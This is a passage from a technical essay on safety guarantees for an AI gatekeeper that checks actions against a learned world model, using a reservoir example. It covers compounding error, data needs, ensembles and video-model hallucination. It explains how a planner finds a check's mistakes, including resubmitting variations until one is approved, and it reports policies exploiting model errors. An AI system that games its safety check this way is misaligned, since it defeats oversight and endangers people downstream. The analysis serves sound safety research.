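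Bian and Abate describe the bound as a guessing game that shows how hard such an error is to see. An observer sees a full 1,000-step record from either the model or the world, chosen by a fair coin flip, and guesses which one produced it. With a gap of 9.5%, the best possible observer is right about 55% of the time.

To keep the *added* risk to one in a million over 1,000 steps, δ has to be about one in a billion. The table gives the largest added risk for other cases.

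| One-step error (δ) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.000000001 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

Frequent measurement doesn't remove this risk. An inspector could confirm every hour that the dam is intact, and the dam would still have the same chance of breaking in the next hour.

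For any δ above zero, the bound approaches 1 as T grows. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound then gives no information. A better proof could not tighten it, because the dam example reaches the bound at every horizon. The model predicts that the dam never breaks, but the real dam is certain to break eventually. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr to argue that progress has to come from training models differently, since the analysis cannot be tightened further.

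The discounted bound stays finite over an unlimited run only because it gives almost no weight to the distant future. With δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.999, the dam is certain to break eventually, after about 14 months on average, yet its discounted harm is only 9.1% of the maximum. Discounting therefore seems a poor way to certify a dam, though it may suit a company comparing profits.

A guarantee can hold over an infinite run if the one-step errors shrink fast enough. If the error at step t is δ/t², the errors add up to no more than about 1.64δ, but the model would have to keep improving at that rate forever.

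### How much data would it take?

The easiest model to test is one that predicts a single next state and has never been wrong. If its error rate were δ, it would pass n independent tests with probability (1 − δ)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/δ. So 30,000 correct predictions support an error rate of at most 0.0001 with 95% confidence, and three billion support one of at most one in a billion. At one prediction an hour, three billion would take about 340,000 years. A processor that performs a billion operations a second could collect them in three seconds, but it would also complete a 1,000-step horizon in a microsecond.

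Random outcomes need far more data, because the tester has to estimate their probabilities. According to *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020), on the order of d/δ² observations are enough to learn a distribution over d possible outcomes to within δ. The δ is squared because the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. A bound by Berend and Kontorovich, which appears in *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021), includes the constants and gives about 8/δ² observations for ten outcomes and 95% confidence. That is 800 million observations for δ = 0.0001 and 8 × 10¹⁸ for δ = 10⁻⁹.

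These figures are for one action in one state, but the bound requires δ to hold for every action in every state. If the number of possible outcomes is unlimited, no fixed number of observations is enough for every distribution, so the engineer has to assume something about the distribution's shape.

The data needed grows much more slowly with the horizon than Kearns and Singh's proof suggests. Their proof requires a number of visits to each state that grows with the fourth power of T, so doubling the horizon would multiply the visits by 16. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that if the total reward in a run cannot exceed 1, the number of complete runs needed to find a near-optimal policy grows only with a power of the logarithm of the horizon. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling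 the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, then showed that for a fixed number of states and actions, the number of runs need not grow at all. Their result also covers estimating the value of every policy, so it applies to the chance of harm if we score a run 1 when harm first occurs and 0 otherwise.

The dam shows how this is possible. Suppose it breaks with a small probability q per hour, so the risk over T hours is about Tq. With n runs of T hours, an engineer has about nT hours of data, and the typical error in her estimate of q is √(q/(nT)). The error in the total risk is T times this, or √(Tq/n), which depends on the total risk and the number of runs but not separately on T. If the risk is 1%, then 10,000 runs will include about 100 breaks and give an estimate of roughly 1% ± 0.1%, whether a run lasts a day or a year. The general bound of Tδ doesn't reflect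 this because it uses the same δ for common and rare events, although the typical error in an estimated probability is much smaller for rare events.

Even with these results, a one-in-a-million certificate requires an impractical amount of data. The total amount of data still grows with the horizon because longer runs contain more steps. The number of runs in Li and colleagues' theorem also grows with the fifth power of the required precision, so a precision of one in a million contributes a factor of 10³⁰.

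The engineer could instead test the policy directly. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over 1,000 steps is below one in a million, she would need about three million runs without harm, or three billion steps, the same number as in the smallest test of the model. Data from testing the model can also help evaluate other policies, as in Wang and colleagues' algorithm. A direct test covers only the policy that ran, and it exposes the village to any floods that policy causes.

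For most physical systems, data alone cannot establish a δ of one in a billion. The evidence has to come largely from knowledge of how the system works, such as the laws of physics or a program's source code. Another option is to use a model that overapproximates the system's behavior, so that each probability doesn't have to be estimated so precisely.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

Total variation distance counts every disagreement in full, however harmless. The reservoir model with the missing centimetre of inflow is an extreme case. If nothing is random, the predicted and true levels never coincide, so δ is 1 and the bound allows any risk after a single step, even though the 50 cm margin lasts for 50 steps. The bound on state error is more useful for errors like this.

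If the water level were rounded to the nearest 10 cm, the prediction and the true level would usually match. But near the boundary between two bands, a 1 cm error would always put them in different bands, so the worst-case δ would still be 1.

The same feature explains why errors in probabilities do not seem to grow exponentially, as distances do in a chaotic system. A tiny error in a deterministic prediction already counts as total disagreement, so by this measure it cannot grow.

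Even for suitable systems, the true error can be much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate tested their bound on an invented weather model for a holiday resort, with rain and humidity as the state. They divided the continuous humidity scale into 1,000 bands and computed the chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three as 0.365437, with an error bound of 0.003. The exact answer was 0.365845, so the true error was about a seventh of the bound.

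The coupling bound also assumes the worst about everything that happens after the runs diverge. In many systems, the effects of past events disappear over time. If a computer restores a clean copy of its disk every night, yesterday's wrong prediction about a file has no effect on today's files.

Suppose each step shrinks any difference between two distributions over states to at most a fraction κ of its size. The difference between model and world then never exceeds δ/(1 − κ), by the same reasoning as for state errors with L below 1. With κ = 0.9 and δ = 0.0001, the chance of finding the water above the limit at any given hour differs between model and world by at most 0.1 percentage points, however far ahead that hour is.

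This limits the error at any one moment. The chance of *at least one* flood during the run can still drift away from the modelled chance, because each hour adds another chance of a flood and the reservoir's return to normal doesn't undo the damage.

### When only the average error is known

Like the Lipschitz bound, the bounds in δ require the largest error anywhere, which tests on recorded data cannot determine. But an average is enough if it covers the states and actions that the policy visits in the world. If the model's average one-step error over these is δ̄, the added risk is at most Tδ̄. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a discounted version in which the average covers the states that the policy visits *in the model*. An engineer can easily generate those states by simulation, but she still needs data from the world to measure the model's error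 in each of them.

The recorded data usually come from some other policy, such as the decisions of the reservoir's former human operators. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma for this case, with an extra term for the difference between the two policies. It measures that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. As a fraction of the largest possible total, the extra term is

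2√2 · √q/(1 − γ),

where q is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. The term remains even if the model is perfect on the recorded data. With γ = 0.999, it stays below 1 only if q is less than about 0.000000125. If the operators chose between two actions with equal probability, the AI could choose one of them at most about 50.025% of the time before the bound became useless.

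A real policy change could easily be larger than that. Suppose the reservoir model is perfect except when the reservoir is nearly full, when one prediction in ten is wrong. Under the human operators, the reservoir was nearly full for one hour in a thousand, so the average error on their records is 0.0001. An AI that keeps the water high to generate more electricity would spend all its time where the error is 0.1, and after ten steps the added risk could be 65%. An AI that searches for the most profitable action the gatekeeper will approve may well end up in such states.

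## How does choosing actions make model error worse?

When the reservoir AI keeps the water high, its model's error rate is a thousand times higher than the rate estimated from the operators' records, even though the model is the same. Engineers usually measure a model's error on recorded actions that somebody else chose. The planner, the part of an AI system that compares possible actions and picks one, can raise the error by picking the very actions that the model wrongly approves, or by taking actions that lead to states missing from the model's training data.

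Dalrymple and colleagues give a guarantee of the same form as the bound on added risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ per step, a policy proven safe in the model stays safe for T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. But the bound δ has to hold for the actions the planner chooses, and an estimate of δ from old records may be far too low.

### How selection finds the check's mistakes

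Suppose a planner generates 1,000 candidate actions, of which 10 are unsafe. The gatekeeper approves every safe action and wrongly approves 1% of unsafe ones. On average, it approves 990 safe actions and 0.1 unsafe ones, so an approved action picked at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe.

Now suppose the planner picks the most profitable approved action, and the 10 unsafe actions are the most profitable, as releases that leave the reservoir too full might be. The planner then takes an unsafe action whenever the check approves at least one of the ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. This is about 950 times the earlier risk, even though the check is as accurate as before.

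A wider search makes the problem worse, even if the share of unsafe candidates stays the same:

| Candidates | Unsafe candidates | Risk if chosen at random | Risk if unsafe actions score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

The example assumes that more profitable actions are more likely to be unsafe. If scores were unrelated to safety, the top-scoring approved action would be no riskier than a random approved one. The example also assumes that the model's misses are independent. If all ten unsafe actions exploit the same flaw in the model, they pass or fail together, and the risk is 1%. But a planner that finds such a flaw can use it again at the next step.

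Asking the agent for a new proposal after each rejection is also a form of search. If the check has an independent 1% chance of missing each variation on an unsafe action, an agent that keeps submitting variations has an even chance of getting one approved within 69 attempts.

Selection can even turn random noise into bias. Suppose 1,000 settings of the dam's gates would all leave the water at the same level, and the model's prediction for each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A planner that picks the setting with the lowest predicted level will get one whose level the model underestimates by about 3.2 cm on average, an effect called the optimizer's curse. With fresh noise every hour and no gauge, these errors would use up the 50 cm margin in about 15 hours, compared with 2,500 hours without selection.

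### Measurements of model exploitation

Researchers call this problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and earning high returns from them in the model but not in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies when a model's uncertainty makes the worse of two policies appear better. An error equal for all policies would not change their ranking.

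*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small policy inside a learned model of a video game. The policy learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game does not allow.

Recent work has found similar behaviour in models for physical robots. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy for a humanoid robot had to grab a box. It learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, and when it did, the box in the model teleported into its grasp. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in several baseline runs, policies trained in a video world model partly collapsed into actions that made little sense in reality but earned high reward in the model. Such training can raise a policy's apparent performance while lowering its real success rate.

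A planner can fail because its world model omits a single mode of the system's behaviour. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) tested planners on world models written as computer code, with one mode missing. Over 100 paired episodes, the planner got stuck at the boundary of the missing mode every time and lost essentially all of the return available to a planner with the true model. It still sometimes scored better than random actions, which the paper attributes to the shape of the reward.

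*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) varied how hard the planner searched. The flaw was in a learned reward scorer, which rates outcomes, rather than in a model of the dynamics. Harder search lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, harder search maintained or improved the return on all but one task, so most of the decline came from the scorer's errors.

On a drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's rating of the executed episode rose sharply while the true return fell. On another task, and with human labels, the rating fell too. The paper attributes the lower ratings to plans that looked good when the planner made them but no longer did once it replanned.

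The researchers examined the planner's proposals in batches of 256 to see why ordinary tests gave no warning. Each proposal was a random variation on a plan from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The variations alone lowered true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and choosing the ones with the best scores recovered only part of the loss. On the window task, the variations lowered true return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. A scorer that ranks plans somewhat well can therefore still do harm if the search moves the planner away from a plan that already worked.

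Other experiments found little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link arm swings itself upright, and found small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step helped keep them small, but acknowledges that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

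*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether a planner that follows the model's gradients exploits the model's errors more than one that samples plans at random. Every planner overestimated its return, by 2.05 to 2.19 units on ten-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 on thirty-step plans, though the two ranges came from partly different sets of models. The planner that used gradients alone overestimated the least on ten-step plans but the most on twenty-step and thirty-step ones. The paper found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling led to more exploitation than sampling alone. Because all the planners search for the best plan, comparing them cannot show how much of the overestimate comes from the search itself. The paper attributes the overestimate to a value estimate deliberately skewed upwards during training.

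### How actions lead to unfamiliar states

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the usual procedure of collecting data, fitting a model, and computing the best policy for that model. If the data rarely include some region, the model may predict much better outcomes there than would actually occur. Optimising against those predictions then favours policies that go there.

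Their bound on the resulting loss multiplies the model's average training error by a mismatch factor. This factor is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the training data. For the AI that keeps the reservoir nearly full, the factor is 1,000. If the AI visits a state that the operators never visited, the factor is infinite.

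Ross and Bagnell's solution is to fit the model to the states that its own policy visits. Each round, the engineer collects half of the new data from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's flights, and half by running the current policy. She then refits the model to all the data collected so far and computes a new policy. Because half of each round's data comes from the current policy, that policy visits any state-action pair at most twice as often as the pair appears in the round's data. The model's average error under the policy is therefore at most twice its average error on that data.

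The new model then produces a new policy, which may visit different states, so one round is not enough. Ross and Bagnell prove that after enough rounds, either the best policy in the sequence performs well or no model of the chosen type fits the combined data. The mismatch factor for the learned policy disappears from the bound, but a factor for the comparison policy remains, because no method can guarantee matching a policy that spends its time in states with little data.

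One test of the method used a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In each of two hovering tasks, fitting the model to data from one fixed source worked for only one of the three sources, while the iterative method worked with all three. An earlier iterative method, which used the expert's flights only in the first round, improved at first and then stopped improving, apparently because it had too little exploration data.

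This is good evidence for collecting data from the policy that will run, but doing so is risky. The early policies are the most likely to exploit the model's errors, and they have to run in the real system to reveal them. The humanoid robot's engineers ran the exploiting policies on the robot and used the data to correct the model, after which the box no longer teleported. A failed grasp does little damage, but running an exploiting policy on a real dam could cause serious harm.

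The corrected model may also be accurate only for the policies that supplied the data. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that such models often degrade sharply when used with other policies. This is a serious limitation for a gatekeeper, which has to judge actions that nobody has tried.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, and that we should therefore *assume* that the distribution of situations will shift. If it does, an error rate measured on past data is not enough by itself to support a guarantee over a long sequence of actions.

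### When people respond to predictions

In Ross and Bagnell's analysis, the world always responds the same way to the same action in the same state. People, however, may change their behaviour because of the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a borrower more interest. The higher payments make default more likely.

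Suppose the default rate is 5% plus half the rate the bank predicts. A model trained on old records predicts 5%, and 7.5% of borrowers default. After retraining, the model predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 10%, where it matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable, because retraining it on the data that results from its predictions doesn't change it.

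Each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable value, much as an existing state error shrinks when L is 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model if the measure of prediction error is smooth and curves strongly enough around its minimum, and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, if a traffic model predicts a jam, drivers could avoid the road and keep it clear. The next model would then predict a clear road, and drivers would return and cause a jam.

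A stable model makes accurate predictions, but the outcome may still be bad. In the bank example, using the model doubles the default rate, and the model eventually predicts that doubled rate correctly.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge even when the model strongly influences the outcome. The result requires part of the outcome to be independent of the model, and a penalty on large predictions. Suppose the default rate is 5% plus 1.2 times the prediction. Retraining without the penalty would push the prediction up until it reached 100%. With a penalty that halves each new prediction, the prediction settles at 6.25%.

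However, the actual default rate is then 12.5%, twice the prediction. Hardt notes that the penalty changes where retraining settles, and shows how to estimate the strength of the feedback from two consecutive updates if that strength is constant. Without such a correction, convergence could falsely reassure a gatekeeper while the model still underestimates the risk by half.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

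A planner tends to choose actions that the model overrates, so one remedy is to lower the scores of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. To estimate that uncertainty, engineers train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data, usually from different random starting points. The models should give similar predictions where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce little constrains them, so disagreement among them is a sign that their predictions may be wrong.

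PETS, a method that Chua and colleagues published in 2018, used an ensemble to include this uncertainty in planning. MOPO, from Yu and colleagues in 2020, added an explicit penalty for training on recorded data:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − w × uncertainty,

where w sets the degree of caution. Suppose one release earns 100 units of profit and the models' predicted levels differ by 1 cm, while another earns 110 and they differ by 20 cm. With disagreement as the measure of uncertainty and a penalty of 1 unit per centimetre, the adjusted rewards are 99 and 90, so the planner chooses the familiar release. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, list MOPO among the defences against errors in a model's dynamics.

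An ensemble can also block an action if any of its models predicts harm. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each miss 1% of unsafe actions. If their misses are independent, there is a one in ten billion chance that all five miss a given unsafe action, and the risk in the example with 1,000 candidates falls from 9.6% to one in a billion. If they all miss the same actions, the risk remains 9.6%.

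Models trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps. If all five models leave out the condition of the river bank, for example, comparing their predictions will not reveal the omission. Liu and colleagues observe that checks based on disagreement between models are fairly reliable in well-explored regions but much less reliable in unexplored ones, where the checks matter most.

### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

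*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement tracks error over long rollouts in models that learn from camera images. Such a model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers change. The researchers used two versions of a common design, the recurrent state space model, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a hopper and a walker.

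They trained each version five times per task and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. For each trained model, they picked ten starting states where the ensemble agreed most and ten where it disagreed most. They then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. To find the true outcome, they replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with those in the rollouts.

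The position error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but after the first few steps the ensemble's disagreement did not reflect this. Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it began high, as it should, but quickly fell to the same low level.

The researchers attribute this to the latent state drifting towards regions that were common in training. The ensemble's members agree there because they were trained on many similar states, but the real robot is in a different state. By contrast, on a comparable task, an ensemble that predicted joint positions directly, without images, became unstable from an unfamiliar start. Its members continued to disagree strongly, which correctly indicated that the predictions were unreliable.

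Across 1,000 random starting states per trained model, the drift also made the model systematically overestimate rewards in rollouts without new observations. The regions common in the training data seem to be those where the robot performs well, since most of the data come from a policy that was learning to perform well. When the model received a new observation before each prediction, its reward predictions were accurate.

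The evidence that the error grows is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The researchers used an extra network to read body positions out of the latent state, and that network makes its own errors. It is unlikely to explain the growth, though, because predictions that used new observations went through the same network and stayed accurate from familiar starts. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues call these findings observations, not definitive results. All the tasks were simulated, and other latent designs may behave differently.

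Berger and colleagues did not test a planner that penalises disagreement, but their results suggest how one could fail. If a plan entered an unfamiliar region, the planner would penalise it for a few steps, until the predicted state drifted back to a familiar one. For the rest of the rollout, the planner would count overestimated rewards with almost no penalty. Increasing w would raise the penalty on the first steps but would barely change it on the later ones. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve the problem, and that the latent models themselves may have to change.

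## How far ahead can learned world models predict?

How far ahead a learned world model can predict depends on what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose a camera films the reservoir, and a video model trained on recordings generates images of what would follow each action. The AI proposes closing the gates, and the generated images show the water level falling by 20 cm. The images look realistic because reservoir levels do fall by 20 cm, but closing the gates would have raised the water level.

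Another model might predict that the water will rise 5 cm if the gates close and fall 5 cm if they open, when the true changes are 20 cm each way. It ranks the two actions correctly, but a gatekeeper that relied on it could let the water pass the limit. A model that is within 2 cm of the truth for every action could still be wrong about which of two similar actions leaves the water lower. A gatekeeper needs predicted states that are accurate enough to compare with the limit and that rank safe actions above unsafe ones, and a model that produces realistic images won't necessarily meet either requirement.

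Liu and colleagues express part of this difference with Bayes' rule. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is proportional to

p(s′ | s) · p(a | s, s′).

Here p(s′ | s) measures how plausible the change is when the action is unknown, and p(a | s, s′) measures how likely action a is to have caused it. The sinking water is a plausible change, but the action is unlikely to have caused it. *World Action Verifier* uses a separate model for each factor. One proposes plausible future states, and the other infers an action that could lead to each. If the world model predicts that the action would lead to a state very different from the proposed one, the robot tries the action and adds the outcome to the training data.

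In the developers' own tests on nine simulated tasks, this made the world model twice as efficient at learning from data. A verifier used to choose what data to collect only has to rank the likely errors correctly, but one used as a gatekeeper would also have to estimate their size.

### Shorter rollouts

One way to limit drift is to end each rollout before the error has grown much. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO; Janner et al., 2019) trains a policy on simulated experience. It takes a state from the recorded data, runs the model from there for a few steps, sometimes only one, and starts again from another recorded state. In the reservoir example, five-hour rollouts from every hour of a year's records would cover the whole year with no predicted level more than 5 cm wrong.

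This works for training because the recorded states already exist. A gatekeeper judging a 50-hour plan cannot start a rollout from the true level at hour 40, because hour 40 has not happened yet.

A fixed rollout length is also a compromise, since most models are more accurate in some states than in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) let the length depend on the state. Their method estimates the long-run reward from a state by simulating h steps and adding a learned estimate of the reward after that. They prove that the error from simulating is at most a constant K times the discounted sum of the model's one-step errors along the path the policy takes *in the real world*. The method can therefore learn this sum from recorded transitions, by treating each one-step error as a reward and using a standard algorithm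 for predicting total reward.

Suppose the reservoir model is wrong by 1 cm an hour, except near the overflow channel, where it is wrong by 100 cm an hour, and the policy brings the water there in two hours. Without discounting, the summed error is 1 cm for a one-hour rollout, 2 cm for two hours and 102 cm for three. The method weights each length in proportion to exp(−summed error/τ), so a smaller τ favors shorter rollouts. With τ = 10 cm, rollouts of zero, one and two hours get weights of 37%, 33% and 30%, and a three-hour rollout gets almost none.

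Xiao and colleagues illustrate the adaptive method in a four-room maze, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and entirely wrong in the fourth. Learning with a fixed rollout length diverged. The adaptive method used longer rollouts where the model was accurate, and it outperformed both the fixed-length approach and a model-free method.

The weights only compare one rollout length with another, because the method has no value for K. K limits how fast the predicted reward can change with the state, so in an unstable system it depends on the growth factor L and can be very large. A gatekeeper would need K to turn the summed error into a guarantee. The learned error estimate is also likely to be least reliable in states that the records do not cover.

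### Training on several steps at once

Another approach changes the model instead of the rollout. *Multi-Timestep Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of doing this on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole.

They began with models that take the current state and the next h actions and predict the state h steps later in a single jump. They trained separate models for jumps of 1 to 100 steps and chained the shorter ones together to reach 100. Longer jumps generally gave better predictions. On data from a half-expert policy, accuracy improved steadily with jump length, but on data from random actions, only the 50-step and 100-step models clearly did better than the rest.

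A model that predicts 100 steps ahead in a single jump never uses its own output as an input, so its errors cannot compound. But it does not predict the 99 states in between, so a gatekeeper could not use it to check that the water stays below the limit throughout. The multi-step model of Asadi, Kim and colleagues has a separate block of the network for each prediction step. Benechehab and colleagues note that this reduces error accumulation but makes the model larger.

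Their main proposal keeps the one-step model but trains it by running it for h steps and minimising a weighted sum of its errors after each step. When the researchers put all the weight on the error after two steps, the one-step predictions got worse.

Suppose, for example, that a float returns halfway to its resting position every second, so a displacement of x becomes 0.5x and then 0.25x. A model that predicts −0.5x after one second puts the float on the wrong side of its resting position, but after two seconds it predicts 0.25x, which is correct. This model and the correct one both have zero error at two seconds, so training on that error alone could produce either.

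Weights that shrink exponentially with the number of steps worked best. The improvement in long-range accuracy was especially clear on noisy data, and policies trained with these models matched or outperformed those trained with ordinary one-step models. These are the developers' own results on one simulated task.

Benechehab and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Talvitie's hallucinated replay (2014), which feeds the model its own imperfect outputs during training so that it learns to recover from them. The resulting models had lower one-step accuracy but sometimes led to better policies. A gatekeeper that checks a long plan in advance might benefit from this training, but one that measures the true state before every action would do better with a model that is more accurate over one step.

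Another alternative to chaining single steps is to generate the whole sequence at once. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares a one-step model with a diffusion world model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. In an interactive video, however, each new action affects the frames that follow, so the model cannot generate the whole video in advance. Ding adds a memory to such models and evaluates the coherence of the generated world separately from compounding error. The world can be incoherent even without compounding error. For example, a door may disappear when the camera turns away and back, even if every frame is sharp.

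### Where a video model goes wrong

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks (including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games) and kept ten more for testing. They use "hallucination" for any output that looks plausible but does not match reality, and distinguish three types by where in the model the error arises.

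A perceptual hallucination happens before the model predicts anything. When the model compresses an image into a latent state, it may encode an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. In one example, the model placed the agent and the goal of a new maze correctly but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. A fresh camera image would not correct this error, because the model would misread it in the same way.

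In an action-marginalised hallucination, the model largely ignores the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among different recordings. If this raises the prediction error by less than 10%, they conclude that the actions had little effect on the prediction. A gatekeeper with such a model would predict nearly the same outcome for every proposal.

A scene-diverging hallucination is a physically impossible event that occurs during a rollout. In Pong, for example, the ball teleported back into play after a point.

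Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the training data. To test this, they collected 50 new runs for each unfamiliar task in several ways and trained the model further on each set. The table compares the results. The image score measures how much better the predicted video matched the real one than a still image of the last frame did. Each increase of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold reduction in squared pixel error. The planning score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a planner performed using the model.

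| Data added for the unfamiliar tasks | Image score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Runs with no actions | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where errors seemed likely | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Choosing random actions without any model scored 0.118.

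The added data greatly improved the model's image predictions. Without it, the model's squared pixel error was roughly 18 times that of the still image. Planning improved much less, and adding data from random actions or from no actions made it worse. The planning scores come from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a model can get much better at predicting images without getting better at guiding actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* likewise argues that realistic video can be unreliable for control and that a model can capture what matters for a decision while producing poor images.

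Much of the image error on unfamiliar tasks came from perception. When the model only had to compress and reconstruct an image, it scored 38 dB on familiar tasks and 17 dB on unfamiliar ones. The best public image compressor in the comparison, Wan 2.1, scored about 36.5 dB on both, probably because its developers trained it on far more varied data.

Hansen and Wang also developed three signals that indicate where the model is likely to fail. The first decodes a predicted code into an image, encodes it again, and measures how much the code changes. The second measures how much the prediction shifts while the model is refining it. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures how much the results differ. On 9,000 test sequences, each signal's correlation with the error had an absolute value of about 0.8. The sequences lasted 24 frames (1.6 seconds), so this does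 not conflict with Berger and colleagues' finding that disagreement can fade during longer rollouts while the error continues to grow.

The developers ran these tests on simulated tasks, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results apply to larger models or real robots. The experiment supports their explanation in the case of unfamiliar tasks, where data were obviously missing. More data can reduce the error added at each step, but it does not reduce the growth of earlier errors in an unstable system.

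*MEND* (2026) proposes correcting errors during the rollout. It finds that a hallucination usually affects only part of the scene and becomes more concentrated as it grows. Its method identifies suspicious patches of a predicted scene and moves them towards valid values, leaving the rest unchanged. The corrected scene may be plausible but still differ from the true one. In the maze example, a complete set of walls from the wrong maze might not look suspicious.

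### A horizon computed from the model

In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) asks what an engineer can guarantee about a prediction before seeing the outcome. The guarantee relies on symmetry. Suppose a robot pushes a box across a level table. If we rotate the robot, the box and the push by 90 degrees, the box's path should rotate by 90 degrees too. A model with this property built in is called equivariant.

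Wang proves that an equivariant model's error is exactly the same in the original and the rotated situation, at any horizon. The proof requires four assumptions:

- Rotating the scene rotates the model's internal description of it in a corresponding way.
- Rotating that description and the action rotates the model's next prediction.
- The real dynamics have the same symmetry.
- The rotation preserves distances in the internal description.

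If these hold for a few basic changes, they hold for every combination of those changes. In one experiment, six checks covered all 64 combinations of six changes. A guarantee about the planner's performance also requires the planner and its cost function to respect the symmetry.

The theorem guarantees that the error is the same in every orientation, but not that it is small. If the model is wrong by 30 cm in one orientation, it is wrong by 30 cm in all of them. The assumption that the real dynamics are symmetric also fails easily. If the table is slightly tilted, the box slides further in one direction than in another. When the symmetry is only approximate, the difference in error between two orientations can grow exponentially in an unstable system.

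Wang also bounds the error in quantities that the world conserves. Suppose water sloshes chaotically between connected tanks without any being lost. If the model gains or loses at most η litres per step, its error in the *total* volume after T steps is at most Tη, even though its prediction for each tank may soon be useless. A safety specification that depends only on such a total could therefore remain usable for much longer than one that depends on how the total is distributed.

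Wang also computes a prediction horizon from the model alone. The method looks for a way of measuring distance, which may vary from state to state, such that one step of the model never stretches a small error by more than a factor Λ. If the scale of this measure varies by at most a factor r across all states, the horizon is

T = [ln(tolerance/starting error) − ln r] / ln Λ, rounded down.

If r is 1, this is the logarithmic horizon formula with Λ as the growth factor. With Λ = 1.1, a tolerance of 1 and a starting error of 0.001, raising r from 1 to 10 cuts the horizon from 72 steps to 48. The calculation is valid only if the limit on stretching holds at every state in a region the model never leaves, and only while errors are small enough for the model to respond almost linearly.

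Like Lorenz's test with two nearly identical starting states, this calculation measures error growth only inside the model, so a model that leaves out the river bank could have a long certified horizon and still fail to predict the flood.

A model with accurate one-step predictions can still have the wrong error growth rate. Wang trained an equivariant model and an ordinary one on a chaotic system with 40 variables. The ordinary model's one-step predictions were very accurate, but it overestimated the fastest rate of error growth by a factor of about 3.4. Wang then used each model's prediction horizon to decide when to take a limited number of new measurements, with the same model making the forecasts in both cases. With the ordinary model's horizon, the system used up its measurements too early, and forecasts exceeded the permitted error in a median of 63% of steps, compared with 10% with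 the equivariant model's horizon.

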